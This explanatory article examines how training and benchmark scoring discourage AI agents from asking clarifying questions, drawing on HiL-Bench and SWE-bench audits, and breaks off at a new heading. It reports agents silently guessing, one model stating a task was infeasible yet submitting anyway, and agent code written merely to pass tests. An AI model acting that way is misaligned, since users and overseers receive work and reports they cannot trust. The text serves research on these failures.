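# How training and benchmark incentives make asking questions costly for AI agents

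## Why an agent or a new employee might guess instead of asking

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching files, running code or querying a database, as well as by writing text. The people who assign those tasks often leave something out or use an ambiguous word, so the agent has to guess what they meant or ask. Researchers who tested agents on incomplete tasks in 2025 and early 2026 found that the agents mostly guessed. One explanation is that developers train and score agents in ways that give credit for finished answers but not for questions. Two competing explanations are that agents do not notice when something is missing or unclear, and that people would rather not answer questions.

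### One request, three responses

Suppose an official at an education department gives a coding agent access to a database of schools and asks it to rank them by test results, leaving out the overcrowded ones. The "overcrowded" filter comes from a database task in a published benchmark. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) took coding and database tasks that leading models could already solve and removed some of the information in them or made it vague. In this task, nothing available to the agent defines "overcrowded", and no column in the database records it.

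The benchmark includes only missing details that an agent could not find in its environment or discover by trying likely values. Looking around first, as a sensible agent would, therefore does not help, and the agent can only guess, ask or stop.

An agent that guesses might decide that more than 30 pupils to a teacher makes a school overcrowded, write the query and return a ranking. The official may have meant enrolment above the building's capacity, and couldn't detect the mismatch from the ranking alone. Guessing here means acting on an assumption about the missing information without checking it with the user. An agent that writes "I have assumed 30 pupils per teacher" above the ranking is still guessing, although the official now has a chance to catch the mistake. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates stated assumptions from silent ones in research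 agents, which search the web and write long reports. The agents most often responded to an incomplete query by making a silent assumption, and they asked less often than they stated an assumption. The paper labels the silent runs "Unaware", which slightly overstates the evidence, because a model that shows no sign of recognizing a gap may still be able to recognize it.

The agent could instead ask the official what counts as overcrowded. This is a clarifying question, which an agent asks the person it works for to get information that the task requires and the agent lacks. Agents can ask such questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for this called AskUserQuestion, and other coding products have similar tools.

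The agent could also stop and report that it cannot complete the request as written. Declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", is called abstention. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts a request for clarification as abstention, which makes sense for a test of whether agents hold back when they should. But the difference matters to whether asking is worthwhile, because an agent that asks can finish the job if someone replies, while "I don't know" leaves the official without a ranking and the agent without a definition. A test could therefore give partial credit for "I don't know" and still make questions worthless by providing nobody to answer them.

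Asking and stopping work best early. Liu and colleagues describe agents that are told to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one. They cancel first and then find that no suitable seat exists, so the traveller has no flight by the time the agents explain the problem.

An employee who gets the school request in their first week at the department could guess 30 pupils per teacher, ask someone, or admit to being stuck. They could also find last year's report or watch a colleague. If the report contains the definition, they no longer need to guess or ask, but if it only contains someone else's ranking, they may end up copying that person's guess.

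### What can be wrong with the task

The word "overcrowded" makes the school request an underspecified task, meaning one whose instructions leave out, state unclearly or contradict something needed to do it as intended. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, counts missing information only if it would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. An official's failure to mention the font for the ranking would not count, because a competent analyst could succeed without knowing it.

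Trinh and colleagues sort the gaps in their tasks by what has gone wrong:

| Gap | What the agent faces | Examples from database tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | A value the task needs appears nowhere | "Overcrowded" schools, with no definition; "quick pit stops", with no duration |
| Ambiguous request | Several readings are valid and lead to different results | "Countries in the Middle East"; the "early days of the platform" |
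| Contradictory information | The instructions cannot all hold | Patients who must be both middle-aged and geriatric; a request about northern California that names southern schools |

The distinction between the top two rows is slight. "Early days" lacks a cut-off date much as "overcrowded" lacks a threshold, and another team might have put them in the same category. Contradictions are more distinct and tend to be easier to spot from the instructions alone. Many of the other gaps appear only once work has begun. An agent may read "filter out the overcrowded ones" without difficulty and notice the problem ten steps later, when it looks for the relevant column. By then it has written half the query and has an obvious way to finish it.

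Requests like this are common. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and examined cases where the researcher rewrote a query after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final version added information, most often a limit of time, place or population. The sample is small, and rewritten queries are especially likely to have omitted something at first. But larger, paid jobs also tend to leave out information. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 100 software commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and report that such commissions typically begin with critical requirements unstated.

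### How training and scoring reach the agent's behaviour

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Further training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of responses that a person or a program has judged to be good.

The judgement is often a preference rating, in which a person or a model compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers need far more of these judgements than people can supply, so they use a batch of ratings to train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the agent's model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the agent's model towards the responses that scored well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the agent's model directly on the rated pairs, without a reward model. Both methods are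 commonly called preference training.

Suppose raters see the tidy ranking of schools beside the question "What counts as overcrowded?" If they usually pick the ranking, training makes questions rarer, even if nobody intended that. There is some reason to expect raters to prefer the ranking. The common errors in preference data listed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include longer answers looking more helpful and raters preferring fluent wrong answers. A question is short and leaves the work undone, and a rater who doesn't know what the official meant can't see that the ranking is wrong.

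When a program can check an agent's work, developers can use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result passes the check. For the school request, the check could compare the agent's list with a correct list. An agent that guessed the right threshold would receive the same reward as one that asked for it. If the training set-up includes nobody to reply, asking uses up a step without giving the agent any information.

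Benchmarks influence what developers build, even when their scores aren't used directly in training, because developers compare models by those scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common method of scoring, and the program or model that scores each output is the grader. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, the agent receives a bug report or feature request from a real software project and writes a change to the code, and the grader runs the project's tests on it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the pressure to score well on benchmarks keeps models guessing at facts. Most of the prominent benchmarks they examined use a binary grader, which awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification.

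Suppose the agent's guess at the threshold has a one-in-five chance of being right. Guessing is then worth 0.2 points on average and asking is worth 0, so the agent gives up 0.2 points by asking. Even if the guess had only a one-in-a-hundred chance, the agent would still give up some expected score or reward by asking. This loss is independent of the burden on the user, which here is perhaps twenty seconds of the official's time. A question could take the official almost no time but lose the agent many points, or the reverse.

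Much of this penalty for asking comes from single-turn evaluation, in which a test or rating covers only one response and the user never replies, so a question cannot lead to a better answer. If the official could reply, and the answer raised the agent's chance of a correct ranking from 0.2 to 0.9, asking would be the better choice even under a binary grader that scores only the final ranking.

Developers can hardly keep people on call for thousands of test runs, so the agent's questions usually go to a simulated user, a model that plays the person. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave theirs the full description of each coding task and told it to answer only from that description, or to say it did not have the information. Preference ratings can also include a reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), the rater answers the model's question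 and then judges whether the final output matches what the rater had in mind. If asking first and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, so that the model does not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

### The comparison with newcomers at work

New employees need a lot of information that their colleagues take for granted, and *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* (Miller and Jablin, 1991) calls the effort to get it critical to their success. Asking is often the quickest way, but a question also shows what the asker doesn't know, and a newcomer may expect to look incompetent or become a nuisance. This expected loss of standing is the social cost of the question. When it seems too high, the newcomer may guess or copy how others do the work, even though the manager might have gladly answered in twenty seconds. Newcomers do ask some kinds of questions.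 The 205 new accountants surveyed in *Newcomer Information-Seeking* (Morrison, 1993) got technical information mainly by asking and relied on observation for other kinds. The meaning of "overcrowded" is arguably technical, so a real new employee might ask about it.

In this comparison, scores and ratings can keep an agent from asking questions much as fear of embarrassment keeps a new employee from asking. In both cases the question would help the work, but a penalty that has little to do with the work discourages it. If responses that contain questions score badly during training, they become rarer, and an agent can end up behaving like the anxious employee without any anxiety. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison with students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. They point out that outside school, someone who makes up a birthday soon gets embarrassed. Embarrassment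 can therefore discourage bluffing as well as asking, but an agent whose only feedback is a binary score gets no equivalent lesson against bluffing.

### Three views of why agents guess

Guessing is not a fixed trait of language models. Scores on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which runs the tasks described by Trinh and colleagues, ranged from about 4 for GPT-5.3 Codex to about 80 for Muse Wonder 1.0 in early December 2026. Most of the high scores belonged to recent models. Developers may have changed what they reward, or the models may have become better at spotting gaps, but the scores alone don't establish the cause.

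The incentive view holds that agents guess because training and scoring penalize questions too heavily. It predicts that agents will ask more once questions are rewarded fairly, even if nothing else about the agents improves. It also predicts that a model will often recognize a gap when asked to look for one but ignore the same gap when given only a task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports this pattern in older models and suggests that the rewards may be the cause.

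On the missing-skill view, the agent guesses because it does not realize that it needs to ask. Reducing the penalty for questions would then do little good. An agent under pressure to ask would still miss that "overcrowded" is undefined and might ask about the sort order instead. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on commercial coding agents, supports this view: "Asking well is not the problem. Knowing when to ask is." The disagreement with the incentive view is narrower than it looks, because bad incentives could explain why the skill is missing. A model that was never rewarded for noticing gaps had little occasion to learn how. The two views still differ on whether today's agents notice the gap and guess anyway, and so on whether better incentives would change their behaviour at once or only after further training.

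Defenders of the user-burden view worry about over-asking, which is asking when the answer would not be worth the user's time and effort. Under-asking is failing to ask when it would be. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions in software tasks, warns that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result. Li and colleagues add that a client may not be available throughout a long project, which is as much a reason to ask early as to ask little. If the user-burden view is right, much of what looks like under-asking is sensible restraint, and users who receive more questions should end up no better off once their own time is counted. This prediction is weaker where a mistake is hard to undo. Even a developer who wanted as few interruptions as possible would have reason to let the agent ask before it cancels a flight.

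## The view that scores and ratings make questions too expensive

Whether questions cost an agent too much depends on what they ought to cost, and a short calculation gives a standard. Count a result that matches what the user wanted as worth 1 and any other result as worth 0. Let p be the agent's chance of success if it guesses, q its chance of success once the user has answered a question, and c the burden of the question on the user, on the same scale. On average a guess is worth p and a question is worth q − c, so the agent should ask when

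q − p > c.

The agent should ask when the answer would raise the chance of a good result by more than the question's burden on the user. A burden of 0.05 means that the user would accept a drop of five percentage points in that chance to avoid the question.

Suppose that, for the official who wants overcrowded schools left out of a ranking, the agent has a 0.4 chance of being right if it guesses (p) and a 0.9 chance if it asks (q), and the burden of asking is 0.05 (c). Guessing is then worth 0.4, and asking is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. These inputs could be quite wrong without changing the decision, because guessing would be better only if the burden exceeded 0.5 or the guess were right more than 85% of the time.

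If a single-turn grader scores the same agent, the official never replies, so there is no improvement from 0.4 to 0.9 and q drops out of the calculation. Asking is now worth 0 and guessing is still worth 0.4, so the agent loses 0.4 by asking, which is eight times the burden on the official.

In real conversations, some users won't reply. If a user replies with probability r and the agent otherwise uses its guess, the gain from asking shrinks to r(q − p). With half of users replying, that is 0.25, still five times the burden. Wrong results can also do harm. If a wrong result is worth −L instead of 0, the gain grows to (q − p)(1 + L), so it doubles when an error does as much harm as a success does good. The rule also assumes that the agent can roughly estimate how good its guess is, which people who hold the missing-skill view would dispute.

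### Benchmarks that mark only right and wrong

Kalai and colleagues make a general version of the argument about scores, though it covers saying "I don't know" rather than asking questions. They consider a test-taker who knows that the grader is binary but not which answers it accepts, and they represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible graders. Every possible grader gives 0 to an abstention and 1 to at least one real answer. Some real answer therefore has a chance of scoring, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so a model that can search the web faces the same choice whenever the search finds nothing useful.

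In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. The newer model could have matched that accuracy by guessing on the questions it declined and getting one in 26 of them right.

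That comparison shows how two existing models rank on accuracy. It can't show that OpenAI trained o4-mini to guess because of such rankings, and the two models differ in many other ways. But it does illustrate how accuracy rankings conflict with OpenAI's own guidance. The same announcement cites the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which states that asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. A model that followed this advice would lose points on an accuracy ranking.

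Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations in mid-2025 and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which each pick a handful of tests from a much larger collection. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields.

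The exception was WildBench, in which a grading model scores responses to real users' chats from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that "I don't know" may score below a flawed answer. A clarifying question would probably get a 3 or 4 too, since it solves nothing by itself. Yet of the ten tests, WildBench has the requests most like the official's, so it is the one where a question would most often be the right response.

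Ten evaluations are a small sample, and HELM's wider collection includes some tests that accept "I don't know". The list is also more than a year old, but the pattern has held at least for coding. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all coding benchmarks, including ones that first appeared in 2026, still count a task as solved when the submission passes a fixed set of tests.

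The argument so far does not address asking questions. Kalai and colleagues' formal model has only one turn, and they list asking questions among the ways of signalling uncertainty that it leaves out. They also set aside ambiguous requests. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones is wrong only because of something outside the conversation, while they define an error using only the request and the response.

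Part of extending the proof from abstentions to questions is easy. A grader that gives a question 0 scores it the same as an abstention, and the proof doesn't depend on what the zero-scoring response contains. The proof can also cover ambiguity if the test-taker's uncertainty about the grader includes uncertainty about what the user meant. For example, one possible grader accepts rankings that use 30 pupils per teacher, another accepts rankings that use building capacity, and neither accepts a question.

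It is harder to show that a reply would have helped. The only fault in a test that gives "I don't know" 0 is that it treats an error as no worse than admitting uncertainty. A test that gives a question 0 ends before the agent can use a reply. The size of the missed benefit depends on the gap between q and p, which Kalai and colleagues had no reason to estimate. They propose partial credit for admitting uncertainty, which would leave that gap unmeasured.

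### Ratings given before the user replies

Preference ratings shape a model more directly than benchmark scores do. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, write down what a chatbot should aim for and what preference training makes it aim for, and compare the two. A user has a goal, and the request expresses only part of it. Ideally training would

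maximize the average of U(goal, request, first response, reply, …, last response),

where U is how useful the conversation is to the user and the average runs over real users. Preference training as commonly practised tries to

maximize the average of U(goal, request, response),

where the average runs over requests and goals in the developer's lab. The second formula has no replies in it, so nothing that a question leads to can count in the question's favour. It also puts raters in the place of users, and the raters have to infer the goal from the same incomplete request that the model received.

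Herlihy and colleagues expect ratings to discourage questions, because raters seldom see a conversation in which a question helped. Such a conversation needs more than one turn. Raters also prefer long answers, which can cover several readings of a vague request at once. The user has to read it all, though, and earlier work that the paper cites suggests that users like long answers less than raters do.

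*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* gives much the same account. Raters usually see the conversation so far and rank possible next turns, which may lead them to favour "complete but presumptuous answers". In the paper's example, GPT-4 and Gemini each responded to a request about football by assuming one meaning of the word. Both papers offer the explanation as a conjecture, and neither includes a study of raters choosing between questions and answers. Comparing models before and after preference training tests the explanation more directly.

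Herlihy and colleagues measured how often requests are incomplete and how much a first-turn judgement misses. They took 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats with language models, and had a model sort them by how much information was missing. In more than 23% of the requests, the missing information made a good response difficult. For example, one user asked for places to park near 72nd Street. The figure is rough because the researchers checked the sorting model only against artificial requests. They suspect it would be higher among novices, since many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting.

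The researchers then built artificial requests for film recommendations. Each user had up to four requirements, and the request revealed all, some or none of them. GPT-4 mostly recommended films straight away, even when the request revealed at most one requirement. To measure how much asking a question would have helped, the researchers ran two-turn conversations with a simulated user who disclosed a requirement only if the chatbot asked about it. They scored the recommended films by the share of the user's requirements met.

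Conversations that opened with a question scored zero after the first turn, because the chatbot had not yet named a film. They did much better after the second turn, especially when the request had left out the most. A rater who stopped after the first turn would have seen only the zero. Questions were also the shortest responses to read, while direct answers to the vaguest requests were the longest, because GPT-4 added explanations and extra titles. Herlihy and colleagues use length to estimate the user's effort, which probably makes questions look slightly easier for the user than they are, since the user also has to write a reply.

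Changing the instructions was enough to change the chatbot's behaviour. When the researchers told it to ask about any important factors missing from a request and otherwise to answer directly, it asked far more about vague requests and made better recommendations for them, while still answering complete requests directly. A gentler instruction, to consider first whether it had enough information, barely changed how often it asked. The first result fits the incentive view, since a sentence of instructions is unlikely to supply a missing skill. But for the vaguest requests, the chatbot tended to ask more than three questions at once, which the paper classes as interrogation.

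The simulated user in the film experiment always replies and always tells the truth. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be unwilling or unable to do this, and that for some of them the better recommendation would not be worth the effort. The experiment is also weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

### A request with three readings

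How much an early rating distorts the comparison depends on how users' intentions are distributed. Suppose many officials ask an agent to rank schools "by test results", and 50% mean average scores, 30% mean pass rates and 20% mean improvement since last year. The agent can either ask which measure the user means or rank by average score, its best guess. Assume it always produces the right ranking once it knows which one the user wants.

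| First response | What a rater sees before any reply | Users who end up with the ranking they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking by average score | A finished ranking | 50% |
| "Average score, pass rate or improvement?" | A question | 100% |
| "Average score or something else?" | A question | 80% |
| "Should the highest come first?" | A question | 50% |

The 80% assumes that the agent ranks by pass rate when a user replies "something else", which satisfies the 30% and disappoints the 20%.

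A rater with no stake in the request has little reason to prefer any of the questions to a finished ranking. If all raters are like this, the ranking wins every comparison even though it fails half of the users. Raters who put themselves in the user's place do somewhat better. The half who have average scores in mind still pick the ranking, and the other half may pick a question, so the question ties at best. If anyone in the second half picks the ranking because they like the look of the finished table, most raters will have favored guessing.

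Once users have replied and seen the final ranking, the first question in the table has worked for all of them and the guess for half. Subtracting a burden of 0.05 for asking gives the question a score of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for the guess. This is the earlier rule with p at 0.5 and q at 1. Rating later also separates good questions from bad ones, which a rater could easily confuse at the start. Asking whether the highest should come first has the same 50% success rate as guessing, and the method in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* favors the direct answer in such ties.

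Waiting for the reply does not help if developers then only count votes. Users who wanted average scores get the right ranking either way and would rather have skipped the question, so they vote for the direct answer. The other half vote for the question, and the result is again a tie. But asking lowers success by 0.05 for each user in the first group and raises it by 0.95 for each user in the second. Averaging success across users, as the paper's scoring formula does, preserves this difference, which a vote count discards.

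Three readings is a reasonable assumption. The paper's test set contains 1,960 short factual questions that people typed into Google, and 1,172 of them are ambiguous, with 3.7 acceptable answers on average. The value of asking depends on how evenly users divide among the readings. If 96% of officials meant average scores, asking would raise the success rate by only 0.04, less than the burden of 0.05, and the agent would be right to guess.

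### Rewards for the finished result

Agents that work through many steps often train on outcome rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that these rewards are hard to cheat if the check is trustworthy, but carry no direct information about which steps were useful. An agent that finishes correctly gets a reward of 1 whether the question it asked at step three was good or pointless.

The effect on questions depends on whether anyone can answer them. Many training environments for coding agents consist of files, a terminal and a set of tests, with no user. If the agent asks a question in its final message, the attempt ends and it loses whatever reward its guess would have earned, as with a single-turn grader. If it asks halfway through and gets no reply, it can still guess, so asking barely lowers its reward. But training then has no helpful question to reinforce, and an agent could go through thousands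 of such attempts without ever asking a question that helped.

When a user is present, training would still favour asking over many attempts, even if lucky guesses and checked answers earn the same reward. Suppose again that a guess succeeds with probability p = 0.4 and an attempt that asks succeeds with probability q = 0.9. If we pair one attempt of each kind, the one that asks scores higher in 54% of pairs, lower in 4%, and the same in 42%. This advantage shrinks as guesses improve. With p at 0.8, asking scores higher in 18% of pairs and lower in 8%, so training still favours asking but needs more attempts to pick up the difference.

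An outcome reward also leaves out the burden on the user, which encourages questions. If a guess succeeds 88% of the time and a question raises that to 90%, asking increases the expected reward by 0.02, even if the burden on the user is 0.05. The incentive view therefore predicts too few questions where nobody replies and, if anything, too many where a simulated user replies and asking carries no penalty, so it doesn't imply that every outcome reward suppresses questions.

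Researchers have faced the same problem with other kinds of checking. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. With three labels, a random choice is right a third of the time, so the training adds a separate reward for finding the right evidence, partly to guard against lucky guesses. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an agent has completed a task in a graphical interface, and lets it probe the interface before reaching a verdict. A reward for correctness alone would treat a correct verdict the same with or without a probe, but *VeriCUA* gives a larger reward for correct verdicts reached without probing. Neither system puts questions to a user, but the two designs show that developers can use rewards to encourage or discourage checking.

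The checks themselves can be so lenient that even a wrong assumption earns full marks. Yao and colleagues collected 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed their benchmarks' tests. For each attempt, an auditing agent wrote new tests based on the task's requirements and kept only those that the reference solution passed. Of the attempts, 34.4% failed at least one new test that survived a further review. Many of these failures came from oversights or from code written to satisfy the original tests, not from missing information. But if developers trained an agent on tests with similar gaps, an agent unsure about an untested requirement would receive full reward whatever it assumed. Both p and q would then be 1, and asking could not increase the reward.

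### Benchmarks with complete instructions

A benchmark designer could object that an agent has no reason to ask questions when the instructions contain everything it needs. A user's answer then adds nothing, so q equals p, and the rule for asking favors the same choice as the grader's scoring. Similarly, an algebra exam doesn't need to test whether candidates are good at asking for help.

This objection is sound for much of the list that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. A problem in a graduate-level science quiz or a mathematics competition usually has one answer, which a capable enough model could work out alone. A model that can't work it out should perhaps say so, but there is no user whose intention it could ask about. Their finding that nine of the ten evaluations used binary grading is therefore weaker evidence about clarifying questions than about abstention.

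Audits of coding benchmarks have repeatedly found incomplete task descriptions, contrary to what the objection assumes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that many descriptions in the original SWE-bench were too vague to establish what the problem was or how to solve it. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Flaws remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, so correct solutions failed, and in 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description didn't mention. The sample leans towards difficult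 problems, so the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower, but these faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

One benchmark task asks for a diagram tool to use the type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. A human contributor could have asked the project's maintainers what to call it. The agent could only guess the name or recall it from training. Recall is plausible because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, working on another problem, recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not specify.

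OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some are broken because hidden tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt. An independent auditor quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviewed the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable, and complained that success meant reading "maintainers' minds".

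Writing tasks from scratch reduces reliance on old project discussions, but it doesn't guarantee complete instructions. Yao and colleagues give an example from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of newly written tasks. The agent has to let users name a file for a program's output, but the description doesn't make clear whether the file's path may contain a colon. The reference solution accepts such paths and many agents' solutions don't, but no test checks for this. Guessing therefore doesn't lower the agent's score here, whereas an agent that guesses in the `get_annotation` problem almost certainly fails, and a question could not have improved the score in either case.

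OpenAI attributes part of the problem to the older tasks having come from open-source projects. People in these projects work on problem reports and code changes together, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. If a benchmark keeps the problem report and the final tests but gives the agent nobody to talk to, the agent can't fill gaps in the report by asking, as those people could.

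Even if designers repaired every task, scoring that ignores questions could still do harm, depending on what models learn from complete tasks. An agent that has never gained anything by asking might carry the habit of not asking over to real users, and Kalai and colleagues describe language models as permanently in "test-taking" mode. But the agent may instead learn not to ask when the instructions are complete or when nobody can reply, which are both good lessons. Only experiments on training, not arguments about scoring, can show which of these it learns.

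Complete tasks also give developers less reason to improve how models ask questions. Two models that do equally well on such tasks get equal scores, even if one asks sensible questions when a real user leaves something out and the other never asks. Some benchmarks do measure this difference. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), for example, has models turn a vague request for software into a requirements document over several turns of conversation. But Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised tests can outweigh the main ones, and the same doubt applies here. The results Google published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 included GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics competition AIME, and a model could get the top score on all five without asking a user anything.

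## The view that models do not recognize when to ask

An agent has to apply the rule for asking to its own estimates of p, the chance that a guess is right, and q, the chance of success after a reply. Suppose the agent ranking schools estimates a 95% chance that "overcrowded" means more than 30 pupils to a teacher, when the real chance is 20%. By its own estimate, a question could raise its chance of success by at most 5 percentage points. It will probably guess, even if the grader deducts nothing for questions and the official is glad to answer.

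The missing-skill view holds that models do not recognize when to ask. The obvious way to test it is to give agents someone to ask, with little or no penalty for asking, and see what they do. If they start asking, the penalty was what had stopped them. Silence is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a missing skill or a habit left over from training.

Other signs help distinguish an agent that notices gaps but holds back from one that can't spot them. The first should ask few questions, most of them good, and should sometimes write that something is missing but continue without asking. Encouragement should make it ask more about incomplete tasks but not about complete ones. An agent that can't spot gaps should ask questions that miss the point, and encouragement should make it ask about complete and incomplete tasks alike.

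### Asking for help in HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues built the most direct test. It has 300 tasks, half of them software tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro and half database tasks adapted from BIRD. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. Agents can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) to compare each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several gaps gets an answer about one at most, and a very broad question gets none. When the model accepted a question as relevant, human annotators agreed 97% of the time, and it accepted 91% of the questions that they considered relevant.

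Most gaps become apparent only during the work, so being able to explore matters a great deal. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps in the task

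Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4 ÷ 50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%. The formula keeps the score close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that asks one good question and then stops would also score poorly, with a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%.

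The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with the tool instead.

| Model | Solved, full information | Solved, with tool | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 1.0 | 25% | 15% | 19% |
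| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 38% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 6.6 | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 72% | 3% | 1.5 | 69% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 64% | 2% | 1.8 | 61% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 2.7 | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 4.7 | 28% | 36% | 28% |

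Precision and recall together are more informative than either score alone. On software tasks, the two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, and most were relevant, which is consistent with being able to ask well but not asking enough. Claude Opus 4.6 asked nearly five questions per software task, but most were irrelevant, so it was willing to ask but poor at identifying what to ask about. GPT-5.3 Codex asked roughly one question per database task, and three in four were irrelevant, which suggests that it lacked the skill and was also reluctant to ask. These interpretations are a little rough because the tool also rejects sensible questions about anything the annotators didn't list as a gap.

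### What the drop from 91% to 38% measures

The drop is large partly because Trinh and colleagues left out gaps that an agent could fill by guessing. They kept a task only if their checking models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the information. In the rule for asking, p is therefore close to 0 and q is close to 0.9.

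This design is a sensible test of whether agents ask, because asking is almost always the right choice in it. But in ordinary work, many omissions have an obvious default and a guess often does no harm, so the 53-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6 does not measure how often the model fails when real users leave something out.

The pass mark also exaggerates the problem, because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. If an agent has a 62% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it asks about all four in 0.62⁴, or 15%, of attempts, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 1 − 0.85³, or about 38%, of the time. This matches Claude's actual score on database tasks, and the same calculation with a 60% chance gives Gemini's 34%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation treats all gaps as equally easy to spot and ignores tasks that fail for other reasons. It also predicts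 less than 1% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 17%. But it shows that an agent can ask about most gaps and still fail most tasks. Recall better measures whether agents notice what is missing, and no model's recall exceeded 50% on software tasks.

### Agents that were stuck and submitted anyway

Trinh and colleagues used another model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by type. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on false beliefs. In one database task, GPT-5.4 was given notes stating that the live database had no economic_resilience column. The agent still matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column and wrote its query around it. In another task, the agent was asked for mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Nothing in these cases suggests that the agent noticed a problem and didn't mention it.

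Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did recognize the problem. It was the only model that explicitly wrote that a task was infeasible, but it then submitted an answer anyway. The paper gives a rate of 45% for submitting despite clear evidence of being stuck or wrong, but that is 9 of 20 failures of one type in runs without the ask_human tool, where an agent has few better options. The rate in runs where Claude could have asked is more informative. It submitted this way in 8 of 20 such failures, only slightly more often than GPT-5.3 Codex, which did so in 12 of 34 but never said that the task couldn't be done.

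Trinh and colleagues call the problem one of judgement, which covers both failing to notice a gap and noticing it without asking. They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so whatever the models lack can be learned. The four models in the table date from early 2026, and some later models score far higher on the public leaderboard.

### Agents that expect something to be missing

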